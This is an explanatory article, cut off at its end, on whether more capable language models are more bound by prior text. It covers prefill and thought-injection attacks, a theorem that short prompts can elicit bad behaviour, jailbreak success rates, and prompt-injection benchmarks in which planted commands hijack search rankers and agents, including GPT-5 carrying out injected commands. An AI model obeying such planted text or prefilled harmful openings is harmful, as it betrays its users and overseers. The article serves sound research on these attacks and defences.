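# Does greater capability make language models more bound by the text already written?

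## How a language model continues text, and what it means to be bound by it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do programs that write software or search the web for a user. Because the model computes every new token from the text before it, that text strongly shapes the output, and someone other than the model may have written it. A developer can type the first words of a model's answer to get a particular format, and an attacker can do the same to get past a refusal. Stronger models might follow such text more closely than weaker ones, or they might depart from it more readily. Researchers have measured this in several ways that are easy to confuse.

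### One token at a time

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define a language model as a conditional probability distribution:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Here w₁ … wₙ is the text so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. The text so far is the *prefix*: everything the model has in front of it when it produces the next token, whoever wrote it. To produce a passage, software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The probability of a continuation of m tokens is therefore a product:

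P(wₙ₊₁ … wₙ₊ₘ | w₁ … wₙ) = P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) × P(wₙ₊₂ | w₁ … wₙ₊₁) × … × P(wₙ₊ₘ | w₁ … wₙ₊ₘ₋₁)

Once a token is drawn, every later token is conditioned on it. Ordinary generation has no step that deletes earlier tokens. A model can write that its last line was wrong, but the wrong line stays in the prefix, followed by the correction.

The formula also doesn't include who wrote each token. The distribution over the next token is the same whether the software drew the word "Paris" from the model's distribution or a person typed it at the same spot. Most systems store intermediate results for earlier tokens to save computing time, but those results also depend only on the tokens. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions, until the chatbot finally names an object that fits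 its answers. If the person has the software generate that last reply again, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it never had a stored object, only the questions and answers. It could have fixed its choice by writing it down, even in a passage hidden from the player.

A model with no record of who wrote a text may still be able to infer whether it wrote the text itself. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) studies one possible clue, how surprising the text is under the model's own predictions. Text that the model sampled from its own distribution will consist mostly of tokens it rated likely, while text from elsewhere will contain more tokens it rated unlikely. The inference can be wrong, because a good imitation would pass as the model's own text, and an improbable sample from the model would look like someone else's.

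### The assistant's turn, the reasoning trace and the prefill

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* covers all later training and turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, using worked examples or reinforcement learning (which strengthens outputs that get a high score). During pretraining, the network only predicts what other people wrote and never receives its own outputs as input. Post-training usually trains only the assistant's side of a conversation, as Asvin G. and Lindsey point out. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe pretraining as teaching the network to simulate many characters, and post-training as bringing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. On any account like this, a post-trained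 model has habits of answering, and inserted text can agree or clash with them.

Chat models only continue a sequence of tokens, as base models do, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that maintains the most widely used library for open models. A *chat template* turns a list of messages, each labelled with a role (system for the developer's standing instructions, user, or assistant), into one sequence with special tokens between the messages. Two models built on the same base model may use quite different templates. To get a reply, the software ends the sequence with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

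Many current models write out their working, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before the final answer. The template usually keeps the trace in a separate block, but for the network it is still part of the prefix. The model computes each token of the answer from the question and the trace together, so a mistake in the trace can affect the answer in the same way as a mistake in the question.

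A *prefill* is text that someone else places at the start of the model's reply or reasoning, which the model then continues. It may be a few words of agreement or several sentences of a finished answer. *J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against prefill attacks, formalizes this by numbering the positions in the whole chat from zero, with the assistant's response beginning at position p. In an ordinary reply, the model generates from p onwards. With a prefill of k tokens, someone else has fixed positions p to p + k − 1, and the model generates only from p + k, conditioned on the request, the template's markers and the k fixed tokens.

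The position of the prefilled text also matters. Hugging Face's software lets a developer prefill either the visible reply or the reasoning field. Prefilling the reply closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model can't reason any further in it. Prefilling the reasoning leaves the block open, and the model continues from unfinished reasoning that someone else wrote, which is called a *thought injection*. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, add a third position, a complete earlier turn that the experimenter writes and inserts under the assistant's label.

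Prefilling began as a convenience for developers. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide, recommended it for skipping preambles, forcing a data format and keeping a role-play character consistent. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from its newer models. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 has not supported prefilling since February 2026, and prefilled requests to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released that June, return an error. Outside researchers therefore cannot test prefills on those models through the public interface. They can still do so on models with downloadable weights, because whoever runs such a model controls the whole sequence.

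Some companies record authorship in the software around the model, though the network receives only tokens. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes a signature field that the service uses to check that a block of reasoning came from Claude. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a stricter check on recent models, under which the service rejects a reasoning block if anyone has changed the messages before it. The purpose is to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models.

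### Four stand-ins for capability

Capability means how well a model performs tasks. It has no unit, so studies put something countable in its place.

The cleanest stand-in for capability is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, compared within one family. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in several sizes by roughly the same recipe. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, uses Alibaba's Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all trained on 36 trillion tokens. It is unusual for the amount of training data to be the same at every size. In Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, which Xin also tests, the larger models saw more text, so a difference between sizes may come from the data. Parameter count also can't be used for most of the strongest models, because their makers don't publish it. *On the Limits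 of Scale* (2026) leaves proprietary models out of its scaling analysis for this reason.

A benchmark score can put models from different families, including proprietary ones, on a single axis. But the results can mislead if the benchmark is too close to the behavior under study. Xin's capability score, for instance, is the share of unedited runs in which the model got every step right up to the point of the edit. A model that scores badly on this also can't carry a false step forward accurately, so some of the correlation between capability and being bound by the text results from how capability was measured.

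Model generation compares a developer's newer release with an older one. This matches what people usually mean by "stronger models", but size, data, post-training and any defences the developer added all change together. The fourth stand-in is reasoning switched on or off in the same model. Anthropic marketed Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 as "One model, two ways to think", and the parameters are identical in both modes. But turning reasoning on also changes the prefix, because the model may then write thousands of tokens of its own between the inserted text and the answer. This comparison is no longer possible on every model, since nobody can turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026.

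These four can give different results even when each is used correctly. Suppose the larger of two models in a family follows an inserted opening more often than the smaller one, and the developer then trains the next generation, at the same two sizes, to reject such openings. The tendency to follow them rises with capability if capability is measured by parameter count, but falls if it is measured by generation.

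### A sum with a false line

Suppose a model has to add 14, 23, 31, 12, 18 and 25. If it keeps a running total, it writes 37, 68, 80, 98 and finally 123, one line per addition. An experimenter stops it after the third line, "68 + 12 = 80", changes the 80 to 90, leaves the rest of the working as the model wrote it, and lets the model continue.

| What the model writes next | Follows the false line | Reaches 123 | New arithmetic slip |
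|---|---|---|---|
| 90 + 18 = 108, then 108 + 25 = 133 | yes | no | no |
| 80 + 18 = 98, then 98 + 25 = 123 | no | yes | no |
| 90 + 18 = 108, then 108 + 25 = 143 | no | no | yes |
| 90 + 18 = 98, then 98 + 25 = 123 | no | yes | yes |

The first measure is dependence on the written steps. Xin's *follows-edit rate* is the share of cases in which both the continuation and the answer agree with the falsified step, so only the first row counts. Xin sorts the remaining runs into repairs, which return to the true sequence, other wrong results, and outputs too malformed to score. Following the edit requires competence, since the model in the first row had to do correct arithmetic from a false starting point. This measure does not show whether the model needed the written steps. If the experimenter deleted the first three lines and the model still answered 123, it evidently could do without them,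 but the same model might answer 133 when the false line was present. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning from whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes after.

The second measure, *recoverability*, depends only on the model's final answer. It is the share of problems a model normally solves that it still solves after a distracting passage is inserted into its reasoning. The passage may be a false step or something irrelevant, such as a few lines from another problem. In the table, the second and fourth rows count as recoveries. The third row is neither a recovery nor a case of following the edit, so neither rate can be calculated from the other.

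The third measure, *self-conditioning*, is a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its earlier turns contain mistakes. Only new mistakes count, such as "108 + 25 = 143". Each line is therefore marked on its own inputs, so "90 + 18 = 108" is correct arithmetic even though the total is wrong. Because a single sum cannot show the effect, the experimenter compares how often new mistakes appear across many runs, some with errors in the earlier work and some without.

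The fourth measure, *prefill detection*, is whether the model correctly answers, when asked, that a passage in its own turn was inserted. Wang and colleagues ask in a follow-up turn and allow two answers, "me" or "not me". They also ask about untouched text, because a model that always answered "not me" would otherwise get a perfect score. They distinguish detection from *prefill resistance*, which is moving away from the direction of the inserted passage, whether or not the model says that someone inserted it. A model might return to 123 without comment and later answer "me" for every line. It might also continue to 133 and then, when asked, correctly answer "not me" for the third line.

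The fifth measure is harmful compliance. Suppose a user asks for instructions for a crime, and an attacker fixes the start of the reply as a cheerful agreement to help. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which such an attack produces a harmful answer, as scored by a judge, usually another language model. Here the opening competes with the refusal learned in post-training rather than with a correct total, and a developer can strengthen that refusal without making the model better at arithmetic. Capability still affects the rate, because a weak model may follow the opening but write instructions too muddled for the judge to count as harmful.

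A model is more *bound* by its prefix when it follows false steps more often, recovers less often, makes more errors after earlier errors, fails to detect or resist foreign text, or complies with more harmful openings. The definitions don't require these to occur together, so a model could carry every false total forward and still refuse every harmful request, however the reply began.

### The question in exact form

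McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, define inverse scaling as a fall in task performance while the model gets better at its original training objective of predicting text. They call a model "larger" if it used more training compute, whether for parameters or data, and warn that compute can mislead in comparisons between model families, which divide it differently. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, use "U-shaped" for performance that first falls and then rises with scale, and McKenzie and colleagues call the opposite pattern an inverted U.

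Using the label assumes that people agree on which direction is worse, and for some of these measures they don't. Someone who supervises a model by reading its reasoning traces wants its answers to depend on the written steps, while someone worried about corrupted steps wants the opposite. It is safer to ask whether the quantity rises or falls.

Let q be a problem, z an inserted text at a fixed position, and z₀ a control, either the unaltered text or no insertion. For an outcome A, such as the answer 133, a harmful reply or a verdict of "not me", the effect of the insertion is

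P(A | q, z) − P(A | q, z₀).

The question for each of the five measures is whether this difference grows, shrinks or changes direction as capability rises. Capability is measured by a proxy named in the study, and q, z and the position of z are the same for every model.

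## The argument that a better predictor follows its text more closely

One reason to expect inserted text to affect stronger models more comes from what pretraining teaches. To predict how a piece of text continues, it helps to know what kind of person or process wrote it. A better predictor should need less text to work this out, and it should then continue more faithfully in the same manner, including the author's mistakes and bad intentions. The argument has four premises:

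1. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the conditional distribution of text, whatever the quality of that text.
2. A better model gets more evidence from the same prefix about the author or process behind it.
3. The inferred author or process determines the continuation.
4. Post-training does not undo this.

All four have some support. But several objections to them also get stronger as models improve, so the argument can't show the direction of the trend without experiments.

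### Prior odds and evidence

Suppose a prefix x could have come from either of two authors, c and c′. Bayes' rule then gives

log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)].

The left side is the log posterior odds, the first term on the right is the log prior odds, and the last term is the evidence in the text. If each of n tokens contributes the same amount e, this becomes

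log posterior odds = log prior odds + e × n.

With natural logarithms the unit of evidence is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1000 to 1 that the author is careful rather than careless, and someone inserts text of the kind a careless author would write. The natural logarithm of 1000 is 6.9, so the text has to supply 6.9 nats of evidence before the two authors are equally likely. A model that gains 0.05 nats of evidence from each token needs about 138 tokens, and a model that gains 0.2 needs about 35. After 50 tokens, the first model gives the careless author a probability of about 1%, and the second gives about 96%.

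A better model would gain more evidence per token about who is writing, because it predicts more accurately what each author would write. Take the false line "68 + 12 = 90" from the earlier sum. A model that can't add gives 90 about the same probability for a careful author as for a careless one, so the line provides almost no evidence about which is writing. Suppose a stronger model gives 90 a probability of 1 in 20 for a careless author and only 1 in 1,000 for a careful one. The ratio is 50, so that single token provides 3.9 nats of evidence, and two such errors would overturn the prior odds of 1000 to 1.

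For simplicity, the calculation assumes that there are only two possible authors, that both models have the same prior, and that all tokens are equally informative, although one wrong number can be stronger evidence about the author than a paragraph of filler. It also assumes that models update according to Bayes' rule and that the author's identity determines the continuation.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the additive form directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant's answers matched a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, and measured how likely the next answer was to match it. They also pushed the model's internal activations towards or away from the persona, which in their account changes the prior. The two effects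 were additive in log odds, and the fitted equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out probabilities.

However, the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples N, in proportion to N^(1−α). If tokens behaved this way with α = 0.5 (a value chosen only for illustration), the two models in the example would need about 19,000 and 1,200 tokens. This slower growth makes the required text much longer and widens the gap between the models from a factor of 4 to a factor of 16. Bigelow and colleagues used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and leave larger, more capable ones to future work.

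Researchers disagree about whether language models are Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, examined this question using the martingale property, which roughly requires a Bayesian's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing one more item. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply priors for statistical models, the evidence is that language models violate this property.

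The formula may still describe their average behavior well. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used Bayes' rule to derive a curve for how models learn a task from examples in the prefix. They compared it with three curves not derived from Bayes' rule, on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were nearly the same, 0.163 for the Bayesian curve and 0.160 to 0.168 for the others. They conclude that the Bayesian reading is compatible with how models behave, but don't claim to have proved it.

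### Matching text, errors included

The usual training loss for a token w after a prefix x is −log q(w | x), where q is the model's distribution. If real text has the distribution p, the average loss is

H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) measures how unpredictable the text itself is. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p, and it is zero only when the two are equal. A model therefore gets the best score by reproducing the distribution exactly, whether or not the text is true. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins to list the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To predict the rest, a model has to infer what else a person with this belief would say. Answering that rutabagas are not sentient would worsen its score, unless people with this belief also write that.

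But real text contains corrections too. Teachers mark errors and forum users contradict each other. Andreas shows a GPT-3 model continuing a story about Pat, who is watching a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber for the first time. The model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, then added that this was incorrect and explained why.

A better predictor should correct an error about as often as people do in text of the same kind. Published solutions probably contain few visible corrections, because authors fix a wrong line before anyone sees it, while transcripts of people thinking aloud contain many. So the premise about pretraining is sound, but it implies that better predictors will carry false lines forward more often only if false lines in their training text usually went uncorrected.

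The loss is also computed only on prefixes that occur in the training data. A false line inserted into a model's own reasoning may resemble nothing in that data, in which case pretraining does little to determine what the model writes next.

### Working out who wrote the prefix

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) studies prefixes that fit the training data badly. One example lists Albert Einstein's nationality, then Gandhi's, and leaves Marie Curie's blank. A biography wouldn't jump between people this way, yet models complete the pattern. In the paper's mathematical setting, every training document comes from one of a family of hidden "concepts", each a simple random process that emits tokens (a hidden Markov model).

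"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" proves that with enough examples, the model's top prediction becomes the best one for the concept behind the examples. This holds if each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples take away. The likelihood of each wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(n × r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. Since r tends to a negative number, this relative likelihood approaches zero as n grows. The formula is the same as the earlier one, but with more than two authors and with examples in place of tokens.

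The theorem assumes a model that fits its training distribution perfectly, so it can't compare better predictors with worse ones. Xie and colleagues' experiments can compare them, but only for small networks trained on synthetic data. With 64 examples in the prefix, accuracy was 60% for a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) with 4 layers, 81% with 12 and 85% with 16. The 12- and 16-layer models had the same loss on held-out text, and their accuracies were within each other's margin of error. An older type of network, the LSTM, reached 96% with slightly fewer parameters than the smallest transformer, so size wasn't the main factor. In-context learning also failed when the examples came from concepts that were absent from pretraining.

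Arora and colleagues trained similar toy models and fitted a coefficient for how much each example changes the model's predictions. The coefficient rose with the length of the examples, particularly in larger models. This fits the premise, but toy models are very different from chatbots.

A better model may also have a stronger prior. If it is better at arithmetic, it should assign a higher probability from the start to a competent solver writing 80. If it models the Assistant more accurately, it should assign a lower probability to the Assistant helping with a crime. In the example, the stronger model gains four times as much evidence per token. To cancel this, its log prior odds would have to be four times as large, so odds of a thousand to one would have to become a trillion to one.

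A smaller increase gives a mixed result. Suppose the stronger model starts at odds of a million to one against the careless author and the weaker one still starts at a thousand to one, with the same gains per token as before. At 46 tokens, both give the careless author a probability of about 1%. The stronger model is harder to move with shorter insertions and easier to move with longer ones. It reaches even odds at 69 tokens, while the weaker model takes 138. The same two models could therefore show opposite trends in two experiments that differ only in the length of the inserted text.

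### From the inferred author to the continuation

Andreas proposes that models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these inferences influence what they write. He built a toy encyclopedia with three types of author: some believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and some believe both. He trained a small network on 10,000 of its articles without labeling them by author. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type of author, the network wrote that type's statements 89% of the time.

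For evidence from real models, Andreas relies on other people's experiments. In one, Lin, Hilton and Evans put different introductions before questions that people often answer wrongly. An introduction that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither introduction contained information about the questions. Andreas says current models only approximate his picture and infer only limited parts of an author's state.

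The simulator view is a broader version of the same proposal. Its supporters compare the network to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to objects that move according to those laws. On this view, the network's ability limits how skilled a character can be, but a better network can also produce a more convincing poor student. This is a way of thinking about models, not a proved result, but it explains why greater ability needn't lead to better answers after a bad opening.

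The premise becomes doubtful when the prefix has no single author. Suppose an experimenter changes one number in an otherwise correct solution. With the probabilities used above, one false line shifts the odds by a factor of 50, so a careful author who slipped is still about 20 times as likely as a careless one. A better model can also detect in more ways that the line doesn't belong. It can calculate that the sum is 80, and it may detect that cheerfully agreeing to help with a crime is out of character for the Assistant who wrote everything else. It could then treat the passage as a slip, a quotation or someone else's interference, each of which leads to a different continuation.

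Even when a model infers a careful author, the text could continue in more than one way. A careful author who has made a slip in arithmetic may check the work and go back, or may not notice the slip and do the rest correctly from the wrong number. A model can therefore continue from an error without having inferred a careless author. That inference is needed only to explain new mistakes in the continuation.

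### What post-training changes

A supporter of the argument can reply that the Assistant is still only a character that the model simulates. *janus simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes ChatGPT this way. If so, post-training has raised the prior probability of that character, and enough contrary text should outweigh it.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a theorem. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behavior, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture

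P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component with a small weight α. They assume that sentences drawn from P₋ favor it over P₊ by more than β nats each on average, and that P₋ never has an expected score above some negative number γ. Then a prompt exists that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

Again the evidence, here β nats per sentence, must outweigh the prior, log 1/α. The result holds for any α above zero. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate β at 5 to 20 and log 1/α at 18 to 30, which is a prior between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. With ε = 0.1, fewer than seven sentences are enough even for the least favorable combination of these estimates.

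The proof assumes that the two-part description is right, and nobody can extract P₋ from a real model. So Wolf and colleagues instead used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat they had fine-tuned to behave badly. Text from this copy made the original chat model behave badly too after roughly three sentences, about as the fitted values predicted.

The theorem has no term for capability. A better model would need a shorter prompt if it distinguishes the two behaviors more sharply (a larger β), and a longer one if it starts from a smaller α. Post-training may change both β and α. The estimate of β was five times as high for the chat model as for the pretrained one, and Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt.

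Following the text can also protect a model. Wolf and colleagues show that in a conversation the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so an attacker has to write more. A prefill weakens this protection because the attacker then writes part of the model's side.

Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the prior for harmful behavior, but the behavior returned when the prefix contained enough harmful examples. In their toy models, fine-tuning on examples of the favored behavior shifted the prior more slowly in larger models, so the same amount of post-training would change a larger model less. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs changed more than the prior. Whether post-training only reweights characters therefore depends on the method.

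Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is a harder case for the argument, because it rewards a run for ending correctly and not for being what some author would plausibly write. Suppose training maximizes a reward R, minus a penalty with weight λ for moving away from the earlier model π₀. The best possible policy for continuing a prefix x with text y is then

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / λ).

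A continuation can repair a false line or carry it forward. The log odds of repairing it over carrying it forward are the log odds under π₀ plus the difference in reward divided by λ. With a reward of 1 for repairing the line and 0 for carrying it forward, and a λ of 0.1, the reward adds 10 nats, which is more than the 6.9 in the first example. Reward can therefore outweigh the influence of the text even if the model infers exactly the same author.

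Actual training usually stops well short of this ideal. It also mostly rewards runs that the model generated itself, so the model is trained to recover from its own mistakes but may never encounter a passage that someone else inserted. This training may not carry over to inserted text. In experiments described in a later section, post-training did not change how much models relied on written reasoning steps.

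### Opposing predictions

The two sides make different predictions for most of the measures defined earlier. The predictions in the table assume that the inserted text is the same for every model. The table lists prefill resistance and detection separately because the argument predicts opposite trends for them.

| As capability rises | If the argument holds | If the objections win |
|---|---|---|
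| Follows-edit rate | rises | falls |
| Recoverability | falls | rises |
| Self-conditioning | grows | shrinks |
| Prefill detection | rises | rises |
| Prefill resistance | falls | rises |
| Attack success rate | rises | falls |

The follows-edit rate is weak evidence for the full argument, because it also rises with arithmetic skill. A falling rate would be clearer evidence against the argument, provided the runs that don't follow the edit are repairs and not new errors. For recoverability, if the argument is right, a long distracting passage should do more damage than a short one, and stronger models should fail sooner. If the objections are right, stronger models should more often identify the passage as wrong or irrelevant and return to the problem.

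Measuring self-conditioning tests the inference about the author more directly, because it counts only new mistakes. If earlier errors are evidence of an error-prone author, a model that uses that evidence better should make more new errors after the same number of earlier ones. Reinforcement learning should counteract this tendency most strongly here, because its training runs contain the model's own mistakes.

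Both sides expect prefill detection to improve with capability. A model that is good at inferring who wrote a text should also be good at recognizing that a passage isn't its own, at least if it can report this when asked. The two sides disagree about whether the model then moves away from the passage, so only tests of whether it resists the prefill can show which side is right.

If the argument is right, harmful openings should succeed more often against larger models when post-training is held fixed, partly because larger models write more usable answers. If the objections are right, these openings should succeed less often, because better models have a stronger prior about the Assistant and developers can train them to refuse after a bad opening. A prefill of three or four words contains little evidence, so a test that uses one mostly measures the prior. To separate prior from evidence,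 an experimenter can insert openings of several lengths and plot the log odds of a harmful answer against length for each model. The starting height of the line estimates the prior, and its slope estimates how much each further token affects the model.

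## Inverse scaling: tasks on which larger models followed a pattern into error

The earliest broad evidence on whether larger models make more mistakes by following the text they are given came from a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. In 2022, McKenzie and colleagues offered money for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. They awarded no second or grand prize, mainly because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

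Each entry was a set of at least 300 prompts with correct answers, plus a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on them. Entrants could have tuned their prompts to the quirks of GPT-3, so the organizers also ran private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. All these models were trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations, and most were base models. On ten of the eleven winning tasks, a model's answer was the listed option it gave the highest probability. Marking wrong answers as right could also have produced inverse scaling, so paid workers checked a sample of each winning task. They agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

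### Memory against the prompt, and the prompt against its own instructions

In the prize task Memo Trap, the model must complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quote ends in "heavy", and its options are "heavy" and "fonder". In almost every family, larger models chose "fonder" more often, and GPT-4 did worse than all the GPT-3 models. In another task, Resisting Correction, the model must copy sentences exactly. The prompt gives examples of exact copying, then a sentence that contains a mistake, such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copy the mistake, while larger ones more often fix it. In Redefine, the prompt sets π to 462, and the model must give the first digit of π.

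In all three tasks, something the model learned in pretraining conflicts with the prompt, and larger models follow what they learned. This is evidence against the idea that capability makes models more bound by the text in the prompt. In Resisting Correction, the instruction, the examples and the misspelled word all call for "prios", but the larger model writes "priors". If it corrected the false line in the earlier sum in the same way, that would count as a repair. Memo Trap is less clear, because "fonder" also continues part of the prompt. But the opening words of a proverb only make its ending more likely if the model has memorized the proverb.

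Pattern Match Suppression tests whether a model can break a pattern when instructed to, without involving a memorized phrase. The prompt instructs the model to write six symbols that alternate between A and B but end unexpectedly, and then gives the first five: A, B, A, B, A. The correct next symbol is another A, but a model that continues the pattern writes B, against the explicit instruction. This kind of failure should grow with scale if better predictors follow their text more closely.

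Two other prize tasks use solved examples to set up the pattern. In Hindsight Neglect, the question is whether someone was right to take a bet. In the ten examples, the good bets all happened to win and the bad ones all lost. The last question describes a bad bet that won, and a model that follows the accidental pattern labels it a good decision. In Repetitive Algebra, the answer to nine equations is 39, the answer to the tenth is 35, and the answer to the final one is 39 again. A model that copies the most recent answer gets the last one wrong.

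On these three tasks, the errors are clearer than the trend with model size. Almost every model scored near zero on Pattern Match Suppression, and the inverse trend there consists of the smallest models getting a few items right, perhaps because they had not picked up the alternation. On Repetitive Algebra, larger models did worse in some families and better in others. Hindsight Neglect gives the best support for inverse scaling, since models started near chance and fell below it from about 10²² operations.

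McKenzie and colleagues also describe an older result closer to the false-line experiment. In 2021, OpenAI researchers tested Codex, a model trained on program code, with prompts that contained subtle bugs. Larger models wrote more correct code after both clean and buggy prompts, but the gap between the two grew with size, so the bugs affected larger models more. Buggy code on the internet is probably followed by more buggy code, so a model that predicts text better should continue a buggy file with more bugs.

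### Trends that turned around

Wei and colleagues then tested Google's PaLM models on the winning tasks. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scaling became U-shaped on six of the eleven tasks and stayed inverse on four, while performance on Repetitive Algebra improved with size throughout. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the six tasks described so far.

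| Task | What pulls towards the wrong answer | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | memory | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Resisting Correction | memory | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Redefine | memory | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | pattern in the prompt | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Hindsight Neglect | pattern in the prompt | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
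| Repetitive Algebra | pattern in the prompt | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 |

The largest model still does worse than the smallest on all three memory tasks, but far better on two of the three pattern tasks. On Repetitive Algebra, the smallest model scored 22%, well below the 50% that guessing would give, so the smallest model, rather than the largest, copied the most recent answer. A model is less likely to copy when it can solve the equation.

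Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. In their account, which they call speculative, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models do the real task. The 1B model also saw only 40 billion tokens of text, while the others saw 780 billion, so the first step in each row is a change in training data as well as size.

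Adding one solved example to the prompt made all four remaining inverse trends U-shaped or flat. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model's score rose from 0.1% to 24.4% when each question came with a different randomly drawn example, but only to 0.2% when all questions shared one fixed example.

The prize tasks are now mostly easy for reasoning models. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, ran nine of them on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. Most of these models were almost perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. More reasoning usually helped or made no difference, although Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with extended reasoning than without it. The runs varied the length of the reasoning and not the size of the model, so they do not show that greater size removed the earlier errors.

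*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares models of different sizes on eight simple tasks in which the answers to all the examples repeat or count upwards and the correct answer to the test question breaks the pattern. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, tended to copy the pattern, and it stayed near 0% on a letter-counting task throughout pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter version did the real task more often, though this ability could suddenly break down during pretraining. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar result for small models that call software tools. They tend to repeat a call that has just failed, but within each family the larger model does so less. Apparently the larger models copy less but don't make better use of the error message.

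### Commands hidden in the text

The prize task Prompt Injection is harder to classify. One version asks the model to capitalize each sentence, gives several examples and tells it not to follow any instructions in the sentences. The last sentence is a command. The right answer continues the pattern by capitalizing the command, so a model that obeys the command breaks the pattern. McKenzie and colleagues group the task with the memory tasks, but the conflict is between two parts of the prompt, and larger models gave more weight to the later part.

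Performance followed an inverted U. The smallest models could not do the task, models at around 10²¹ operations did it well, and beyond that performance fell in every family. The task measures the probability of the right continuation, not the number of correct answers, so part of the fall may come from models becoming more confident in answers that were already wrong. McKenzie and colleagues expected inverse scaling to continue for attacks of this kind, because training did not teach models to distinguish instructions from other text.

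Inverse scaling has continued in some settings. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that rank search results, with commands planted in the documents. Attack success rose fairly steadily with model size in Google's Gemma 3 family. It varied irregularly with size in the Qwen3 family, where the success rate under one attack was 75% for the 0.6B model and 3% for the 1.7B model.

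Comparisons across developers show no clear trend between capability and vulnerability to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, compared attack success with scores on a hard science test and found that a model's family and training recipe mattered more than its capability. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, the attack success rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated planted commands as necessary steps in the user's task and carried them out along with the task itself. Developers can directly train models against this failure to work out who is giving the instructions.

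### Learning that positive means negative

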